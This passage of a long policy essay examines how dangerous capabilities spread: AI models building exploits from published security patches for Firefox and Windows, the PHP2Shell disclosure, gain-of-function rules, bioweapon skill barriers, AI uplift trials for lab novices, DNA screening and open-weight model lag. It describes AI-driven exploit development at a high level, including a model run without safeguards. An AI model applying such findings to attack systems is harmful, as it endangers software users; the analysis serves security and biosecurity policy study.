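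Insiders can also leak exploits. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor's exploit business, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. Good defences against outside hackers would not have prevented the theft.

### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Attackers have become faster at using newly published flaws, but the headline figures do not form a single series. Mandiant, a security company now owned by Google, put the average time between a patch and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

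An average can be negative only if attackers used many of the flaws before a patch existed, so the 2025 figure partly measures how often they used zero-days, not only how fast they could work from a published fix. The 2023 figure also depends heavily on which flaws are counted. Mandiant excluded 15 as statistical outliers, 13 of them zero-days, and the average would have been 47 days with them included.

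Flaws that attackers first used only after the fix came out are a better guide to the patch gap. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear.

All these figures leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have attacked, so the five-day average doesn't apply to a typical flaw. But when attackers want a flaw, defenders may have only a few days to patch it, and they usually can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will want.

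### AI models that work from patches

Turning a fix into an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks, and few people had the skill. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models could do it. They gave Claude Mythos Preview the code changes for 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages, along with Mozilla's severity rating for each flaw and copies of the software from before and after each fix. The model had no internet access.

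It first had to crash the old copy but not the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. It did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then had to read a secret from a file that the software should not have been able to reach. It succeeded with eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release these fixes after adding them to its public code.

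Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the model had to compare compiled programs. The researchers chose 21 flaws in the core of the operating system from January and February 2026. Mythos Preview could crash the machine with 18 of them, and with eight it went from an ordinary user account to full control. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

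Microsoft tells customers which flaws attackers are likely to exploit, so they can install the urgent patches first. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model caused a crash with 13 of these 14, and took full control through one rated unlikely. A company that delays patches because of such ratings is relying on a judgement about human attackers.

These were not complete attacks. The Firefox exploits ran against a single component without the other protections of a full browser, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. An attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge these limits but write that an operator would need "no specialized expertise". That claim goes beyond what they tested, since specialists had set up the machines and written the software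 around the model.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) answered some of these doubts in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They and their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI attacked the full Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the current release, and that it then worked without help. It had to decide which changes were security fixes and which of them to use.

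GLM 5.3 produced web pages that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened them in Firefox. It did this for all six versions of the browser that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about 1,000 dollars per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No company providing access to the model blocked the work.

This is worse for users than the WannaCry case, where a hospital that installed Microsoft's patch in March 2017 was safe from EternalBlue. A Firefox user who installed every update on the day it appeared would still have been open to these attacks, and only Mozilla could close that part of the patch gap.

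Although the price was 1,000 dollars, the whole Firefox project cost more than 100,000 dollars, including failed experiments and the work of building a realistic test environment. A criminal would probably need some preparation too, though possibly less. To attack the most recent versions, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by a published fix with a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent around 100,000 dollars on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, which failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might have worked.

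Epoch's results came out less than five months after Anthropic's, but the tasks were too different to show how far GLM 5.3 was behind Mythos Preview. Restricted models had also improved. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and built 948 working exploits, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

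Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since they needed less than two days for each attack. They recommend keeping security fixes private until the update is ready to ship. That would have helped with Firefox, where the public code was up to several weeks ahead of the release. Keeping fixes private would help less between release and installation, because the Windows tests showed that a model can work from the finished program. Even on Windows Autopatch, a managed service faster than most, an update takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11.

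### PHP2Shell

In the autumn of 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, tried to keep a fix private for two flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. An audit had drawn attention to one of them in 2024, but work on it stalled because nobody then knew how to take over a server with it, and every possible fix threatened to break or slow down other software (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

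The security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Calif had found them through an OpenAI programme that gave open-source projects access to restricted AI models. Greig writes that OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits, but Krazit says OpenAI and Wiz verified Calif's discovery. If Greig is right, an attacker with similar tools could probably have found the flaws too.

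The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, gave the fix in advance to large hosting companies and software distributors. The secret lasted about ten weeks and then leaked out over three days, starting with rumours on social media on 19 October. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October Chainguard, one of the distributors, released software containing the fix before the agreed time, which allowed attackers to study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. The foundation published the patches that day, one day earlier than planned.

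Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports, but Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Even so, the early release gave Chainguard's customers the fix only a little sooner, at some risk to other companies' customers.

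The rumours alone might have been enough for someone to find the flaws. In September, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents had found a different flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. This seems not to have happened at once with PHP2Shell. The foundation examined several supposed exploits on the evening before the release, and none worked.

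Owners took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution on 21 October, some before the patches were available, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended online services. InfoQ reported that server operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. Switching a site off was a crude but sensible way for them to gain time.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it and millions by the next day. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said it had expected attackers to be much faster. One start-up's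 researchers told CNBC that they had built a working exploit in less than a day, so the difficulty held back experts less than it did most attackers.

A few successful attacks then came to light. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed exploitation on 26 October, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). By 29 October the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successes, and another company, Dream, had described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). The intruders in that campaign needed a second exploit in addition to PHP2Shell to gain full control. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported a break-in at a European government body, where the attackers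 reached password data and showed signs of using AI agents. The true number of successful attacks is probably higher, because careful intruders try not to leave traces.

There was still no wave of mass break-ins by the end of October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the advance distribution of the fix, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. He says he had expected worse. On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. It is impossible to tell from the small number of known victims, because there would be few whether the danger was exaggerated or the patches and shutdowns worked.

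By Mandiant's method, PHP2Shell's time to exploitation would be minus four days, based on the attempt that Amazon recorded. That figure does not show that the ten weeks of preparation did much for customers of the large hosting companies but little for others. An analysis quoted by Greig found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that the PHP project no longer fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw reopened the same line of attack on 23 November. Server operators then had to start patching again.

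## Gain-of-function research, skill and materials

Anyone who wants to repeat a published virology experiment needs a suitable laboratory, biological material and skills that take years to learn. The paper supplies none of these, whereas a published software exploit works for anyone who copies it. In 2012 two leading journals published experiments that some experts feared would help terrorists start a pandemic. More than fourteen years later, there is no known case of anyone misusing them. That is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people would ever attempt such an attack and a single success could be catastrophic.

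### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The true share was probably lower, since mild cases often go unrecorded. Human infections were rare because the virus hardly spread from person to person.

That year two teams made modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both teams' work. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which changes in wild viruses would give warning of it.

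In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the teams and the journals to publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had never made such a request and could not enforce it. The government hoped to pass the details to scientists and health officials who needed them. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, but the pause lasted a year.

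Nobody found a workable way to share the withheld details only with approved readers, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full. The board then read revised versions and heard more from the teams, including that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. On 30 March it reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, much as the US State Department used export law against the Liberator pistol a year later.

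The board's request therefore delayed the papers by six months at most. It could hardly have contained the capability among experts, because two laboratories had it before either published. In May 2013 a team in Harbin, China, reported that hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus spread through the air between guinea pigs. Containment among specialist flu laboratories was very brief, if it happened at all, but people without that training apparently still lack the capability.

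### US policy since 2014

The US government failed to control publication, so it turned to controlling which experiments it funded. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework that required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. The panel received only a handful, partly because the agency that wanted to fund the work also decided which proposals to refer.

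A broader policy followed in May 2024 and took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement. Reason (2025) reported that the order broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, ended funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China, and told the health department to suspend experiments already under way. On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The suspensions eventually covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Huxiu.

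The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline of early September 2025. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it infect new hosts and recreating an extinct one. Both H5N1 studies would probably be ineligible for federal funding today.

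Research that might lead to one of these outcomes now needs a recommendation from a new review body, though the funding agency still makes the decision. The review body should normally answer within 90 days, and it may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work raises no such concern. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

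Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, while this policy covers all pathogens and has researchers judge the risk. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters the result could be too lax or too strict. Other scientists object to the suspension of tuberculosis projects, saying the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology fears that the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

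The policy has two large gaps as a means of containment. It only encourages laboratories without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, although officials will explore rules for private research. It also allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body are both in place.

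### Skill that a paper leaves out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published the best-known account of tacit knowledge in weapons work. They interviewed nuclear weapon designers at American laboratories, who described a judgement that people acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if the designers retired without successors, the capability could partly disappear even if every document survived. One of their examples is Britain, which took from January 1947 to October 1952 to develop and test its own bomb, although British scientists had helped to build the first ones at Los Alamos.

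Biology seems to depend on this kind of skill at least as much. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory work to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching a practitioner and failing repeatedly under supervision.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the argument to germ weapons. A Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory needed five years to produce the weapon, even with the full support of a state and designers who wanted it to succeed. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them, and they then spent three more years adapting the process to local equipment and conditions.

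Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a team develops some of the missing knowledge collectively and loses most of it when the members part. A covert group would struggle to build up such knowledge, because the secrecy that protects it from the police also keeps its members from learning from each other. After producing a pathogen, a group would still have to make it in quantity, keep it stable and find a way to spread it.

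Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a group that tried to use biological weapons and failed. According to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, it had a billion dollars and scientists with doctorates but could not mount a successful attack with anthrax or botulinum toxin. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, so a lack of the right material may explain that failure just as well as a lack of skill does.

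A skill barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US Army anthrax researcher who died before any trial.

### What newcomers have managed

In the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They finished in 1967, after about three years, and the laboratory judged the design credible. This counts against the claim that designing a bomb requires an apprenticeship. But the physicists built nothing, and when they wanted to run a test, Livermore's experts told them what the result would have been. A real newcomer would have had to run the tests, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in doing that.

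In 2018, a Canadian team led by David Evans reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct in nature, from DNA ordered from a company. The work cost about $100,000 and took around six months. Horsepox is not known to harm people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it. A World Health Organization committee noted that the work had not required exceptional knowledge or skill.

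That may be true by the standards of a virology laboratory, but Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades. The experiment therefore shows that a small expert team no longer needs a sample of an extinct virus to recreate it, but it is little evidence of what a beginner could do. The new US policy would probably deny such a project federal money, but a drug company paid for this one and the work took place in Canada.

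The price of custom DNA has also fallen, from roughly ten dollars per letter of genetic code around 2000 to ten cents or less by the late 2010s. For most purposes, money is no longer much of an obstacle, but the customer still has to turn the DNA into a working virus.

### Why nuclear material is different

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have built one, even though a few newcomers could design a credible bomb on paper in 1967. A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can dig up or buy on the open market. Producing either takes large, expensive plants that are difficult to hide, and international inspectors account for the material at declared civilian sites in most of the world.

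Control of this material has therefore outlasted the secrecy of the basic design by more than half a century. It is only part of the reason the bomb hasn't spread further, since many countries that could make one have chosen not to, often because an ally protects them. Control also stops small groups much more effectively than states. North Korea, for example, built the plants it needed and tested a bomb in 2006.

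Biology has no equally good chokepoint. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the starting materials are abundant in nature and the equipment is common. An organism also multiplies, so a single sample may be enough, whereas a bomb-maker needs fresh uranium or plutonium for every bomb. Containment has therefore relied more on the required skill being scarce, so it is important to know whether AI can supply that skill.

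### Whether AI can replace the skill

AI models do very well on written questions about laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, says AI can now partly replace knowledge that once took decades of experience to gain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts this, arguing that someone without training can't tell when a model's advice is wrong and that even correct instructions don't teach manual skills. Several groups have since tested both views by giving beginners real tasks.

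Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants' three-day task was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are too few to establish anything, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

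*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants, chosen at random, could consult the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human teacher.

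Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. It also got further through almost every step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

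So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

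Most forecasters expected more from the models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and generalists with good forecasting records. Their median guess for the AI group was 27%. The virologists guessed 40%, which suggests they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

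*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, makes it less clear that hands-on skill was the obstacle. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 60 people who requested materials for it, 31 used the wrong ones or chose the wrong method in their last attempt, often after bad advice from the models. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

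If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Still, much of the failure came from poor information, which a better model can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Hands-on skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 with a workable plan failed.

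AI helps beginners much more when the task stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar effect for writing laboratory instructions.

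| Study | What beginners had to do | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | A three-day laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Biology problems on a computer | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
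| AISI | Writing workable laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds of success | Baseline |

AISI also reports that beginners with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in the cell-growing task. Even where there is a link, it may only be because hard-working people both ask more questions and do better.

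The main weakness of this evidence is its age. The large trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with the much stronger models of 2026. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial of whether the company's new model helped beginners plan such work better than a rival model did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. The company had only begun laboratory trials.

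Researchers may also be testing the wrong people. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than beginners, but they have less to learn. If AI causes a dangerous biological capability to spread, it will probably spread to them first, and trials with beginners would not show this.

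### Screening DNA orders

If AI makes skill less of a barrier, containment will depend more on controlling materials. The best available place to do this is at the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen both the sequence and the customer. Screening matters most for a virus such as smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, so anyone else would have to make it. It matters less for a pathogen that people can find in nature.

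Many of the largest companies have voluntarily screened orders since about 2009, but a buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't do it. The cost of screening also becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, which gives an advantage to companies that skip it. Some laboratories now own machines that make short pieces of DNA. These machines would need their own controls, for the same reason that gun laws now cover 3D printers.

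Screening software can also miss a known toxin if an AI design tool has altered it enough, as *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* recounts. Researchers at Microsoft discovered this and warned the screening companies before publishing. The companies improved their software, which then caught most but not all of the altered designs.

The US government has been slow to make screening compulsory. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but did not bind private customers. Trump's May 2025 order asked for a revised version within 90 days, but none appeared by the deadline. In 2026 senators introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists among the measures that call for strict screening.

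Even compulsory DNA screening would be weaker than the controls on nuclear material, because the world has few enrichment plants with few customers, while DNA companies serve thousands of laboratories with ordinary reasons to order. But screening costs little compared with a pandemic, and it does not depend on how well an AI model explains the work, since a beginner with perfect advice would still need the DNA.

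### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to contain a capability that nobody had yet demonstrated. Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and every known organism uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. The group warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might have few natural enemies. They thought making one would take at least a decade, and they asked scientists not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

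The US policy of July 2026 partly meets this request by counting the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Huxiu reported that no government had passed a law against such research and that some scientists considered a ban premature.

Acting this early has clear advantages, since there is no result to withhold, no company has a product to lose, and several of the few people who could do the work signed the warning. The drawback is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, because far more people now know that mirror bacteria might be dangerous. The signatories evidently judged that the idea was already so public that staying silent would do little to contain it.

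It will be hard to tell whether the warning worked. If nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2040, scientists may have held back, or the task may have been more difficult than the group expected. The restraint also depends on the work staying difficult. A few dozen specialists can agree not to do something, but their agreement would matter much less if better tools let thousands of laboratories try.

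## How fast other developers match a leading AI model

A developer whose model never leaks can still lose its lead, because rival companies are trying to build the same abilities. Falling costs make this easier, and rivals can train their models on the leading model's answers. If one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has the capability.

### Falling costs

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, to 93% accuracy on a standard collection of photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues give this example and attribute such falls in cost to two trends. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months.

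Hardware improvements halve the cost every two years and algorithmic improvements halve it about every nine months, so together they halve it about every six and a half months. At that rate, a cost of $1,000 would fall to about $6 in four years, which is close to the actual fall.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that good. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model than before. The leader benefits from the performance effect too, so it can stay ahead and keep finding new capabilities first. But its lead doesn't stop older capabilities from spreading. A criminal who wants to break into an ordinary company needs a model good enough for the job, and a better model elsewhere stops him only if defenders have used it to fix the flaws he would exploit.

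If the cost halves every h months, a developer with budget B can afford to match a model that cost C after this many months:

h × log₂(C/B)

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If the cost of training an equally capable model halves every 6.5 months, a company with $10 million would have to wait about 22 months to match it, and one with $1 million about 43 months. These figures assume that training costs fall as fast for language models as they did for image classifiers, and that the company has data, methods and staff as good as OpenAI's.

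Leading developers now try to keep their methods secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think improvements to these methods now spread mainly when employees change companies.

A leader can also run out of room to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain very little there and a poorer one can catch up. If performance on a hacking task has a similar limit, the leader's advantage on that task will shrink however much it spends.

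### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. The company feared malicious uses, so it at first published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million version in May, a 774-million version on 20 August and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

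In early June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His version also turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

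The first public copy of similar quality therefore appeared 189 days after the announcement. OpenAI withheld the original for another 75 days, which can have achieved little. Several groups could have released a copy sooner, and it took this long partly because they chose not to. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so withholding the model may not have prevented much harm.

The access effect has since made GPT-2 easy to match. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model of GPT-2's size and quality in a day for $672.

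### Learning from the leader's answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, is trained on the answers of another, called the teacher. If the teacher's full output is available, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other possible next word, which are more informative than the chosen word alone. Commercial services usually reveal only the text, but that was enough to train Alpaca, the chatbot that Stanford researchers built on LLaMA.

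To distil a model, a developer has to query it, so the company that runs the model can make distillation harder by refusing dangerous requests, limiting how much each customer can ask and hiding the model's reasoning. Restricting access to a few selected firms makes distillation harder still.

The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic. It took the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as support for the accusation, since a model would learn little about hacking from one that refuses to help with it. But Kimi K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had trained it less on hacking.

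Followers seem to benefit from something besides the cost trends described above. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about an eleventh as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5. If algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, matching GPT-5 with that much computation should have taken more than two and a half years. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability less than six months after GPT-5's release. Distillation is one possible reason. Others are that algorithms for language models improve faster than those for images, that Moonshot learned from published research, or that the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, is wrong.

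### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It compared them using an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The gap varied widely: DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese company, matched GPT-4 only after about 14 months, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was for a time level with the best closed model.

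Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The increase from its earlier estimate is poor evidence that open-weight developers were falling further behind, because it is well within that estimate's uncertainty and Epoch had also changed its method. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also reports a four-month lag for Chinese models, citing Mozilla.

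The measured lag depends on what counts as a match. Epoch repeatedly resampled its test results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because the open-weight model may still be somewhat worse. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

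GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after 173 days, and its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 after 256 days. Moonshot therefore took under six months to match GPT-5 if a near-tie counts as a match, and more than eight months if it doesn't.

Even the six-month average may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. A separate analysis of 17 tests found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones, though some of the private tests were not completely private. Testers also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, which can slightly lower the scores and make the lag look longer.

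The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found signs of the same problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The private result is probably a better guide to how much the model would help an attacker, since a real target's software won't resemble a published test.

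Hobbyists also have to wait for a model that fits on a home computer. As of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This estimate is for general performance, so hacking ability may take more or less time to reach home computers.

### Hacking ability

The most detailed public measurement of hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

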